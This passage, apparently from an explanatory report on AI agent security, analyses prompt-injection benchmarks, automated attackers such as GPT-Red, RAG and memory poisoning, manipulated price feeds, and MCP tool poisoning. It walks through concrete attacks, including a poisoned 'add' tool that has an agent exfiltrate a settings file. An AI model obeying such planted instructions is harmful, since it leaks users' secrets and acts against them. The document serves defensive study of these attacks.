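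The formula therefore overstates the chance of at least one success when targets vary, but the expected number of successes is still n times p. At an average rate of 0.2%, 1,000 hostile emails will produce two successes on average, whether those successes are spread over many tasks or all occur in the same weak task.

### How current models do

Gray Swan now publishes its results on a website, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, and it collects attacks through its competitions. When the tracker launched in December 2026, iAfrica, citing TechCrunch, reported that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%. Anthropic's models came close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, was the weakest at 94.3%.

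Gray Swan says that it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also gives the developers it ranks the attacks that broke their models, and it tests some models before release, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, shows. Sharing attacks lets developers repair their models, but a new model may then score well partly because it was trained on attacks very similar to those in the test, even if the test attacks themselves were not in its training data.

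Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 come from a similar Gray Swan test with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives an attack success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts on Opus 5 had been independent, its 15-attempt rate would have been about 3%, so here too the later attempts added less than the formula predicts. The attacks seem to have come from a fixed collection, in which case 15 attempts means 15 draws from it. An attacker who studied each failure before writing the next attack might succeed more often.

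Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent. Attacks on the model alone succeeded 3.70% of the time, but none succeeded in 129 scenarios with the "auto mode" safeguards on. According to The Space Lab, these safeguards check the content the model reads for injections, and a separate classifier reviews risky actions before the harness carries them out. The 3.70% rate is therefore the better planning figure for a company that builds its own agent on Opus 5 without comparable checks.

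Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also consistent, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1−0.023)¹²⁹, or about 5%. This calculation assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of what the agent will meet, but Anthropic designed them, and a real attacker looks for situations that a tester left out.

Developers' own figures are hard to compare. In mid-2026, VentureBeat listed what four developers had published. Anthropic reported injection tests for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI reported one test, which used known attacks on the connectors that link its model to other applications. Meta reported results on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 agent tasks. Google published no injection test for Gemini 3, but its next generation then came top of Gray Swan's ranking, so the lack of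 a published test does not show that a model is weak.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

Human attackers are slow and expensive, so OpenAI trained a model to attack its browser agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes this automated attacker, and OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a stronger one.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. GPT-Red earned a reward when its injection worked. OpenAI trained several defender models at the same time, rewarding them for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, familiar attacks stopped working and GPT-Red had to find new ones. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, but does not release GPT-Red itself.

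OpenAI ran GPT-Red on a copy of Gray Swan's competition with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. The gap may partly reflect a difference in effort, because GPT-5.1 joined the competition late and participants attacked it fewer times than the other models. OpenAI's post doesn't say how many attempts GPT-Red or the participants made. Even so, the result suggests that the participants' success rate is not an upper limit on how often attacks can work.

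GPT-Red also attacked a vending machine in OpenAI's office that was run by an AI agent. It had a description of the system and practised on a simulated version, where it could see the agent's tool calls. It then used its attacks on the real machine. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. Dziemian and colleagues reasoned that real attackers know less than their participants did, but this attack shows that an attacker can get around that by practising in private on a good enough copy of the target.

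After training on such attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on just 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Poisoned web pages and tickets, however, are indirect injections. For indirect injections in developer tools and browsing, OpenAI says only that its latest model scored above 97% on several of its tests. Cross's figures for a later model, GPT-6 Sol, show the same gap: 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones. It failed about one time in 10,000 in the direct test and one time in 35 in the indirect test.

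### A vendor's test on longer tasks

PromptArmor, which assesses the security of AI products, argues that most benchmarks use overly simple tasks and outdated attacks. Its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, takes tasks from GDPval, a collection of professional tasks, and adds attacks based on ones its analysts have found in real products. An agent might have to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy while a document in its files is designed to make it send data out or install ransomware.

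Attack success rates range from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5. Across the first 21 models that PromptArmor tested, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases. For models that also appear in other tests, the results are mostly worse.

| Test | What the percentage counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test with GPT-Red | Direct injections that worked | 0.05% | No result |
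| OpenAI's tests of developer tools and browsing | Failures against indirect injection | Under 3% | No result |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, as The Space Lab reports it | Success within 15 attempts | 20.0% | 2.0% |
| PromptArmor's FrontierBreach | Test cases in which the attack worked | 33.3% | 10.0% |

Longer tasks may explain some of the difference, since an agent that reads more documents and takes more steps has more chances to go wrong. The choice of attacks may also explain some of it. PromptArmor advertises the highest success rates on leading models from every provider, so it has a commercial reason to prefer attacks that work, while OpenAI has the opposite incentive when it reports on its own model. Gray Swan's figures lie between theirs, and both Gray Swan and PromptArmor rank Google's Gemini 4 models first.

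Small differences in PromptArmor's ranking mean little. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 2.4% (±2.2 points) and Argon scored 4.3% (±2.9 points), so either could be the better model. The published percentages are all consistent with 210 results per model, and the leaderboard is labeled "k=5". If that means 42 cases run five times each, the real margins are wider than the published ones, because runs of the same case aren't independent.

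### Can better training finish the job?

Training has made injection harder. An early version of GPT-Red found a form of the fake-reasoning attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, and OpenAI reports a rate below 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the transfer tests by Dziemian and colleagues, the same set of attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. That comparison somewhat favours the newer model, because people had chosen some of the attacks for having worked on the older one.

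The main objection is that these numbers come from attacks that existed when the developer ran the test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker learns how a particular defence behaves and then designs an attack against it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues built adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against injection and similar manipulation. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The original tests weren't necessarily careless, because a defence can stop every attack in a collection and still fail against one written specifically for it.

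Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it harder to hijack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on both copies in 40 tasks. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11.

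A gap of that size could be due to chance in a test of 40 tasks, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. They suspect that attack tools find one trick and reword it thousands of times, so the model learns to resist little besides that trick. Both tools reward variety but measure it by differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its measure by changing capital letters.

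The researchers' remedy, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding a new technique and trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks on AgentDojo worked less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to four of the 40 difficult tasks (10%). PIPETTE did much better than the defences that Nasr and colleagues examined, but the researchers chose these tasks because they were vulnerable and tested only small models, so the 10% is not an estimate for commercial agents.

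Making 250 attempts is harder against a live company, where staff might notice any of the strange emails, than on a private copy of the agent, which the staff can't see. Attempts also become easier as automated attackers improve, and other developers or criminals could train something like GPT-Red.

A model can also become harder to hijack by becoming less useful. An agent that stops whenever a document looks suspicious defeats the attack, but anyone who can send it such a document can then stop its work. PromptGuard, a detection tool, removes any email or document that it flags. Under one attack, it blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE did, but the agent it protected completed only 16.19% of users' tasks. With no attack under way, the PIPETTE version of Qwen3-4B was no less useful than the original model. It completed 64.95% of tasks, compared with 61.86% for the original, a difference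 of three tasks if the test used all 97 in AgentDojo. OpenAI likewise reports that training with GPT-Red did not affect GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities.

Developers can probably lower the rates further, and the current rates may already be acceptable for an agent that only summarises public web pages. They are less reassuring for an agent that can move money or read a company's mail, because test results don't cover attacks that nobody has tried yet. A parameterised query blocks even malicious input that its programmer never imagined, because the database doesn't interpret the input as part of the command. The attacker's text can still influence what a trained model does, so some designers try to build agents in which fetched text can't affect which tools run.

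## What happens when live data are false or out of date?

An agent that ignores every hidden instruction still acts on the data it reads. An injection filter would not flag the online shop's false exchange rate of 15 yen to the dollar, because the reply is only a number. False data may come from a document that someone planted in a collection the agent searches, or from a manipulated feed of prices, reviews or sensor readings. Data can also become false after the agent checks them but before it acts.

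### Planted documents

Many agents answer questions from a searchable collection, such as a company's files or a copy of Wikipedia. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program called a retriever converts the question and every text in the collection into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then adds the few texts most similar to the question, often five, to the model's context.

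*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that an attacker's planted text must meet. The retriever must select the text for the chosen question, and the text must lead the model to the attacker's answer. These conditions can conflict, because the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which does not contain an answer.

PoisonedRAG therefore puts a copy of the question before a passage of about 30 words that GPT-4 wrote to support the false answer. For "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", the passage described Tim Cook's move from Apple to run OpenAI. Zou and colleagues planted five such texts per question in a collection of 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia. With either GPT-4 or Google's PaLM 2, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97 of 100 questions. The copied question alone worked only 3% of the time, and the passage alone worked 69% of the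 time.

Later tests suggest real collections are harder to poison. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran the same attack on the same questions and measured a 62% success rate. When they added more correct texts about each question, the rate fell to 11%, because the planted texts had to compete for the few places in the context. The success rate of another attack, CorruptRAG-AK, which optimises each planted text individually, fell less, from 88% to 50%. Programs that try to detect planted texts made little difference to most attacks.

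The attacker also needs to guess what people will ask. *POISONCRAFT* (2025) reports that PoisonedRAG becomes much weaker when the attacker doesn't know the exact question. According to *Confundo* (2026), earlier attacks also work less well when the system splits long documents into pieces, as most real systems do. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes a newer attack that needs one document per question. The document acknowledges the old answer, invents an event that changed it and cites supposed authorities, which can make correct documents look out of date. The paper tested the attack only on small models and samples of each collection.

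Agents that can search the web may still fail to look for other sources. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built four miniature webs about invented people and companies, so that models couldn't answer from memory. They asked 587 questions ten times each, with and without a false article at the top of the first search results. The false article cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. The agents could still reach true articles and make up to 100 rounds of tool calls, but they rarely searched further and remained confident in their wrong answers. A real attacker would have to earn or buy the top position, and newer models may do better.

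A web page about an obscure subject can easily reach the top of search results. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Thomas Germain of the BBC describes getting both to repeat a claim from his own website that he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist. Futurism reports that Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. Futurism also quotes a search consultant who says that a company can publish a list of "the best waterproof shoes for 2026", put its own brand first and probably have AI tools cite it. An agent shopping for shoes could then buy that brand.

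Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, although Google calls this a clarification of existing rules, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. These rules are hard to enforce because planted text reads like ordinary advice. Researchers tried removing user-written sources, screening them with a language model, and checking the finished report for doubtful claims, according to Search Engine Journal. None of these defenses stopped the attack without making the results worse.

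### Manipulated feeds

Data from a feed goes straight to the agent, while a planted document first has to appear in the search results. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost about $136 billion in value within three minutes. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) uses this case to introduce an experiment on AI trading agents.

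Wang and Saxena's main agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. It received prices and news for one of 15 US stocks and had to buy, sell or hold. They added one item to the news and counted a success whenever the agent's decision changed. False information changed the decision in 62% of 3,750 runs, while injected instructions did so in 14% of 3,000. The agent had no tools, so instructions to misuse tools could not work as intended, but excluding them raises the 14% only to 16%. The agent never changed its decision in 150 repeated runs without an added item.

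The trading agent was supposed to treat news as evidence, so it was doing its job when it acted on a report that a chief executive had been arrested. The report worked on all 15 stocks in all ten repetitions. Its success rate fell to zero when Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the urgent wording. This suggests that the model responded to the style of a news flash, although they tested each wording only five times on one stock.

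More capable models resisted only some of the false data. In the five strongest attacks, false items changed 44% of GPT-4o's decisions and 45% of GPT-5's. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false item labelled as adversarial, but changed its decision 46% of the time when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines. GPT-4o withstood false market indicators that contradicted the real ones in its context, but GPT-5 changed its decision 60% of the time under the same attack. A model therefore can't be relied on to detect even a visible contradiction.

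An attacker can also falsify several sources so that they don't contradict each other. *TradeTrap* (2025) places a compromised MCP server between a trading agent and its sources. The server returns false prices and matching invented social-media posts, so comparing the two only makes the agent more confident. Small changes may be even harder to notice. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of 15 academic trading systems, points out that slightly altered prices look legitimate and that the resulting losses resemble ordinary market noise.

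### How many price feeds must an attacker control?

Suppose the shop's purchasing agent restocks headphones. The harness collects prices from five feeds and takes the median, the middle price when sorted. The agent accepts a supplier's offer if it is at or below the median. The true price is about $100, and a dishonest supplier wants the agent to pay $150. The table shows the worst case, in which the supplier replaces the lowest honest prices first.

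| False feeds | The five prices in order | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $98, $99, $100, $101, $102 | $100 |
| 1 | $99, $100, $101, $102, $150 | $101 |
| 2 | $100, $101, $102, $150, $150 | $102 |
| 3 | $101, $102, $150, $150, $150 | $150 |

The supplier must control three of the five feeds. With one or two, it can move the median only within the range of the honest prices, however high a price it reports. In general, an attacker must control m+1 of 2m+1 feeds. An ordinary average would give much less protection, because one feed reporting $348 alongside the four honest prices in the table's second row would raise the average to $150.

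The protection from taking the median of five price feeds depends on the feeds being independent. If each feed had a 1% chance of being false, and the failures were independent, the chance that at least three were false would be about 1 in 100,000. But if three of the five companies resell figures from the same wholesaler, an attacker who alters the wholesaler's figure controls three feeds. If that figure also has a 1% chance of being false, the chance of a false median rises to about 1%, a thousand times higher. The agent still receives five prices under five company names, so the shared source isn't apparent from the data.

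The same thing happens if one MCP server fetches all five prices, since whoever controls that server controls every value. If the harness skips feeds that don't respond, an attacker who blocks two honest feeds needs only two false ones among the remaining three to set the median.

Counting how many documents agree is no safer than counting how many feeds agree. In PoisonedRAG, the five planted texts usually filled nearly all five places in the context, so almost all the retrieved text supported the false answer. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack that spreads a false claim over several plausible documents, which look harmless individually but take effect when the retriever returns them together.

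### When the data change before the agent acts

Data can change between the time an agent checks them and the time it acts on them. If the agent confirms that headphones cost $100 and the seller raises the price to $150 before the purchase goes through, the agent overpays even though every reply it received was true. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, an old problem in operating systems, where an attacker might swap a file just after a program has checked it.

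Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for this flaw in 66 AgentDojo tasks that needed at least two tool calls, examining the correct sequence of calls for each. In 56 tasks, a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could have changed in between. This gave attackers a possible opening, but the figure doesn't count successful attacks.

They then tried three defences with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of calls caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those the agent planned. Combining two calls into one tool worked better, because the model no longer had to read the first result before making the second call. With all three defences, the average gap between the calls fell from 1.77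 seconds to 0.08, and the share of completed runs with the flaw fell from 12% to 8%.

A browser agent may act on a web page that has changed since it planned the action. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, cites follow-up work that found this flaw in ten open-source browser agents. Asking a person to approve a purchase can lengthen the delay between plan and action, and the price may change before the person responds.

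Checking the price again just before the purchase leaves less time for it to change, but it can still change before the order goes through. A better method is to include a limit in the purchase request, such as "buy at no more than $102". The seller's system then checks the price and accepts the order in one step, or rejects the order if the price is above the limit. This works only if the seller's API accepts such a limit and the seller applies it honestly.

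### False entries in memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions to reuse facts and preferences. A false note can affect tasks long after the web page or email it came from has left the context. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that earlier attacks often assumed access to the memory store or the agent itself, but corrupted tool results can also reach memory through normal use.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested five memory systems by adding one malicious text to a single tool result, then giving the agent ordinary tasks in new sessions. In 14.5% to 45.7% of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, depending on the memory system, the text caused the attacker's intended behaviour in at least one later session. Optimising the text for each system raised the range to 30.1% to 71.0%.

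The texts in MemoryDojo were instructions disguised as preferences, such as a request to forward invoices, so these rates don't measure how often a simple false fact survives. The mechanism would be similar if an agent stored a false "usual price" for headphones and compared later offers with it. Yang and colleagues also found that an agent that acts on a false memory may record what it did, and the new record then makes the false entry look like an established practice.

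Memory systems differed mainly in what they did after storing the text. Four of the five stored it in nearly every run, but one of the four, Graphiti, retrieved it in only a third of later tasks because its search often returned related facts without the malicious part. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents were easier to exploit if they wrote and retrieved memories more readily, and that existing injection defences did not cover these attacks.

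An agent's harness can reduce the danger by saving the source and date with every entry and fetching prices again instead of reusing saved ones. This also helps with entries that were accurate when saved, since a price that was correct in March may be wrong in June.

### What the checks can and cannot catch

A digital signature lets the harness confirm who issued a piece of data and that nobody has altered it since. If the five price companies signed their figures and the harness verified the signatures, the compromised server in *TradeTrap* could not pass off invented prices as theirs. But a signature doesn't show that the data are true. The false White House report came from the Associated Press's real account, and a company that signs its figures automatically will also sign wrong ones.

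An attacker can also replay an old signed price. To prevent this, the company has to include the time in the signed data, and the harness has to refuse anything older than a set limit. The right limit depends on the product, since a day may be fine for headphones but even a minute may be too long for a share price. The limit won't catch a new false price, and it lets anyone who can delay the feed stop the agent from buying.

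Checking that values fall within a plausible range catches large errors. A rule that rejects any exchange rate more than 10% away from yesterday's would have stopped the 15-yen rate. However, if the harness compares each price with the last one it accepted, an attacker can move the price gradually. Under a 5% daily limit, a $100 price can pass $150 on the ninth day. Comparing each price with one from an independent source, or with last month's average, makes this harder. Any range will also sometimes reject a real price when the market moves suddenly.

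Independent sources are the strongest of these checks when they exist, but a company has to trace where each one gets its data. Using several agents is not a substitute. Wang and Saxena found that false items succeeded in 74% of runs when agents debated the decision, compared with 9% when analyst agents reported to a trader in a hierarchy. All the analysts read the same feed, and the study did not test separate feeds.

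Confirmation also takes time. A shop can wait an hour for a second source before buying headphones, but a trader who waits that long to confirm a chief executive's arrest has probably missed the price change. In the first minutes after a real event there may be only one report, and the agent cannot tell from the text alone whether it is true.

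## What can a third-party API or MCP server do to the agent that calls it?

A company whose service an agent uses can send the agent a false price, as the feeds in the headphone example might. The company also receives whatever the agent sends, and if it runs an MCP server, it writes the descriptions of that server's tools.

The harness first requests a list of tools from the MCP server, which returns each tool's name, description and input schema (the arguments it accepts). The harness copies all this into the context, and the model picks a tool. The harness then sends the server the arguments, usually with a credential, and adds the reply to the context. With an ordinary API, the developer or the agent writes the code that makes the request, so the API's operator has no tool description to tamper with, but can still see the request and control the reply.

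### Before the agent calls anything

Tool poisoning happens at the first step. MCP sets no limit on the length or content of a tool description, and agent software normally passes it to the model word for word. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) calls this "line jumping" because a server can attack before the agent has used any of its tools.

The security company Invariant Labs built a well-known example, which the programmer Simon Willison gives in simplified form on his weblog. A tool called "add" takes two numbers and a third argument called "sidenote". Its description contains an instruction to read the Cursor editor's MCP settings file first, pass the contents as the sidenote and not mention this to the user. The attack then runs as follows:

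1. The harness loads the description into the context. The user normally doesn't see the full text.
2. The user asks for the sum of two numbers.
3. The model opens the settings file with a separate file-reading tool that the user trusts. Such files often contain keys to other services.
4. The model calls "add" with the two numbers and the text of the file. The server keeps the text and returns the correct sum.

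The malicious server doesn't need access to the user's files for this, because the agent acts as its confused deputy.

A tool's description can also change how the agent uses another provider's tool, an attack that Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025) call shadowing. Unfold describes a case involving a legitimate WhatsApp messaging server and a second server whose tool worked as advertised. Instructions in the second tool's description made the agent send the user's messages, along with recent chat history, to the attacker's number. The confirmation box contained the altered number, but the user had to scroll to see it. The agent doesn't have to call the malicious tool, so that tool's call log might be empty.

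### Arguments and replies

A server can openly request more data than its tool needs. A currency converter needs an amount and two currencies, but its schema might also have fields for the customer's name or, "to improve accuracy", the conversation so far. A model that fills in every field is using the tool as the schema requires, and the server's operator has the data as soon as the harness sends the call.

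The server's reply can contain instructions, like any other fetched text. Unlike someone who plants instructions on a web page, a hostile server receives the agent's arguments before it replies, so it can tailor each reply to the task and return harmless ones when a call looks like a test. It can also try again on the next call.

Through a feature called sampling, servers have also been able to ask the harness to run the model on text they have written. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) reports that attacks through sampling succeeded 58% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 72% against Llama 3.1. These are old models, and the MCP specification of 28 July 2026 no longer lets servers send unsolicited prompts, according to Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri in *The New MCP Specification*. Some older features remain available during a 12-month transition, and Zavodchik and colleagues warn that the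 new version leaves developers to build more of the security themselves.

### Tools that change after approval

A user usually approves a server once, but the harness fetches the server's tool descriptions again in later sessions, so the server can change them after approval. Security researchers call such a change a rug pull. *A Remote MCP Server Can Rug Pull You* (Totten, 2026) gives the example of a server that behaves well for a week and then adds an instruction to copy an attacker on every email.

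A harness could catch this by storing a hash of each description, as mcpseal does. Shaikh and Montaruli (*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, 2026) found no such check in the 11 agent frameworks (software libraries for building a harness) they examined. When they reported rug pulls to the maintainers of the MCP SDK, the maintainers replied that the application should protect itself by reviewing tool calls. Review would catch a call that looks wrong, but the WhatsApp case shows how easily a user can miss one.

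### How often tool poisoning works

Shaikh and Montaruli, who work at the software company Dynatrace, also measured how often tool poisoning succeeds. In July 2026, they tested the 11 frameworks and a model connection with no framework, combining each of these 12 set-ups with 18 models and 45 attacks, for a total of 9,720 planned runs.

In each run, the agent had access to an honest MCP server, with tools for files and web requests, and a malicious one. The user asked for something harmless. A file in the workspace contained a planted secret, and a separate web server simulated the attacker's server and logged every request. Shaikh and Montaruli counted 2,113 of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict (22.9%) as successful attacks.

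| Strongest evidence in the run | Runs | Share of the 9,215 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the attacker's web server | 255 | 2.8% |
| A request reached the web server without the secret | 487 | 5.3% |
| The agent made a call the attacker wanted, but no request reached the web server | 1,371 | 14.9% |

In 1,067 of the runs without a request, the model put the attacker's address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. The tool only recorded the call, but a real attacker's server could have acted on it. In another 290, the agent read a planted file but did not send it anywhere. The 22.9% therefore measures how often the agent did what the attacker asked, and the 2.8% is the share of runs with proof that a secret got out.

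None of the frameworks had a deliberate defence against tool poisoning, so the 22.9% was not measured with defences switched off. Nine of the 12 set-ups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The other three differed for mechanical reasons. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it rejects a second tool with the same name as an existing one, which stopped 250 runs before the model saw anything. In its other runs, attacks succeeded 25% of the time. AG2's rate was only 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing call that the attacker wanted. Smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code, had the highest rate, at 34.4%.

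The choice of framework can matter for a particular model even if it makes little difference on average. Among the nine similar set-ups, the success rate against Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points.

The choice of model mattered more. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 465 runs with Claude Fable 5, 8 of 530 with Claude Opus 4.8 and 245 of 493 with Amazon's Nova Pro. GPT-5.5's rate was 12.4%. Mistral Large 3's rate was 43.7%, about twice that of Mistral Large 2, so newer models weren't always safer. In 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model described the text as a prompt injection but still made the attacker's call.

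Simple instructions often worked, such as one to send a settings file to an outside address "for compliance logging". Instructions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance step succeeded 66% of the time, while instructions in invisible characters failed in all 209 runs. The attacks drew on published techniques, so some models may have been trained on similar ones. Every model faced the same attacks, and an attacker who adapted the wording to one model would probably do better.

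Earlier tests give a wider range of results. *MCPTox* (2025) tried 1,348 attacks based on 45 real MCP servers, and the highest success rate was 72.8%, against OpenAI's o1-mini. An attack counted as successful if the model produced the attacker's call, whether or not the call would have worked. The paper also found that more capable models were often easier to attack because they follow instructions better, but the low rates for the newest Claude models show this is not a general rule. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) compared seven finished applications and found success rates from 0% for Claude Desktop to 100% for Cursor. It used only four kinds of attack, so these extremes are weak evidence about either product.

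### Who should check the descriptions?

Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looks for commands, encoded text and unusual length in tool descriptions. It rejected 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine only mentioned another tool by name, for example to advise the model to use a different file reader. Harmless descriptions have to contain instructions about tools, so a scanner can't reject every instruction.

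They also sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. The developers of LangChain, the most popular of the frameworks, replied that their library is supposed to pass on exactly what the server provides. In response, Microsoft, which makes AutoGen, and deepset, which makes Haystack, both treated an MCP server as something the user has already decided to trust.

The argument from trust is fairly convincing for a local server, which can run its own code on the user's machine and doesn't need to deceive a model, but less so for a remote one. Beretta, Carlock and Pease note in *MCP Tools* that the main concern with remote servers is access to data, and tool poisoning can give the operator data that the user never meant to share, such as company files when the user trusted the server only to report the weather.

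### postmark-mcp

A server can also steal data without giving the model any malicious instruction. Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies, publishes the code of its MCP server on GitHub. A developer copied that code and released it on npm as "postmark-mcp". According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added one line that blind-copied every email to the developer. Other recipients can't see blind copies, so password resets and invoices could leak unnoticed.

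The model had nothing to detect, because it called a tool to send an email and the server sent it. Even a model that resisted every injection would have leaked the same messages, and a scan of the tool descriptions would have found nothing. Comparing the package's code with Postmark's own would have exposed the extra line.

The number of victims is unclear. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. However, ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives about 1,643 downloads in total, little more than one week at Koi's rate. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but this did not remove copies already installed.

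This gradual approach may be less common, since most of the malicious servers in the OX Security data that Infosecurity Magazine reported were already malicious when OX first saw them.

### Why connectors attract thieves

A connector links an agent or application to a user's accounts on other services, so it needs credentials for those accounts. *7 Common MCP Security Flaws and Vulnerabilities* (Doerrfeld, 2026) cites a survey of 5,200 open-source MCP servers by the security company Astrix, which found that 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys. Such keys typically work until someone replaces them. A server on one developer's laptop may hold only that developer's keys, but a company that runs a connector for many customers holds tokens for all of them.

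The theft from Salesloft in August 2025 shows the consequences. Salesloft makes Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep records about their own customers. The connections used OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access through a token instead of sharing a password.

Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. From 8 to 18 August they used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the intruders were looking for more credentials, including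 keys to Amazon's cloud service. They also got into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes connected to Drift. The cloud-security company Wiz therefore advised customers to replace every credential connected to Drift, including those unrelated to Salesforce.

The thieves did this damage with stolen tokens. Although Drift was an AI product, they didn't need to deceive its model or even send it a prompt. Google found no flaw in Salesforce itself, Krebs on Security (2025) reports. Customers were slow to learn of the theft because Salesloft's alert of 20 August asked them to renew the connection without mentioning that tokens had been stolen. Narrowing a token's scope limits what a thief can reach with it but doesn't prevent the theft.

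### Honest servers that attackers can misdirect

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, an open-source server that connects agents to a company's data, had a flaw in its tool for general web requests. *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in NVD, the US government's catalogue of software flaws, describes it as server-side request forgery, an attack in which an outsider makes a server send a request to a place the outsider can't reach directly.

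Suppose the shop configures the toolbox to fetch product details from one supplier's website, and the model fills in only the last part of the address. An attacker plants an instruction that gets the model to choose a page that redirects the toolbox to a private server on the shop's network. The attacker can't reach that server from the internet, but the toolbox runs inside the network and follows the redirect without checking where it leads. The toolbox then returns the server's response to the agent.

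The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0, and Google rated its severity 8.0 out of 10. Google has since fixed the flaw, and the record *CVE-2026-14540* in OSV, an open database of software flaws, links to the fix.

The same versions from 0.19.1 onwards had a related flaw in a tool for health records. A long list of records arrives in pages, and each page includes the address of the next. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026), the tool accepted any address as the next page and sent its access token with the request. An attacker who could insert their own address would receive the token, which might give access to patient records and other services in the company's cloud account.

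Both flaws also occur in software that doesn't use AI. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* reports familiar flaws in three widely used projects, found in a review of about 300 official MCP servers. One was an SQL injection flaw in the server for the Apache Doris database. An agent makes such flaws easier to reach, because anyone whose text it reads may be able to influence the arguments it sends.

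### Agents that trust each other

Some companies divide work among several agents, so the outside service that an agent calls may be another agent. Suppose the shop has one agent that reads customers' emails and another that can query the order database. The database agent refuses requests from customers but accepts tasks from the email agent. A customer hides an instruction in an email, and the email agent passes it on as part of an ordinary task. Because the instruction now comes from the email agent, the database agent may carry out a request that it would have refused from the customer.

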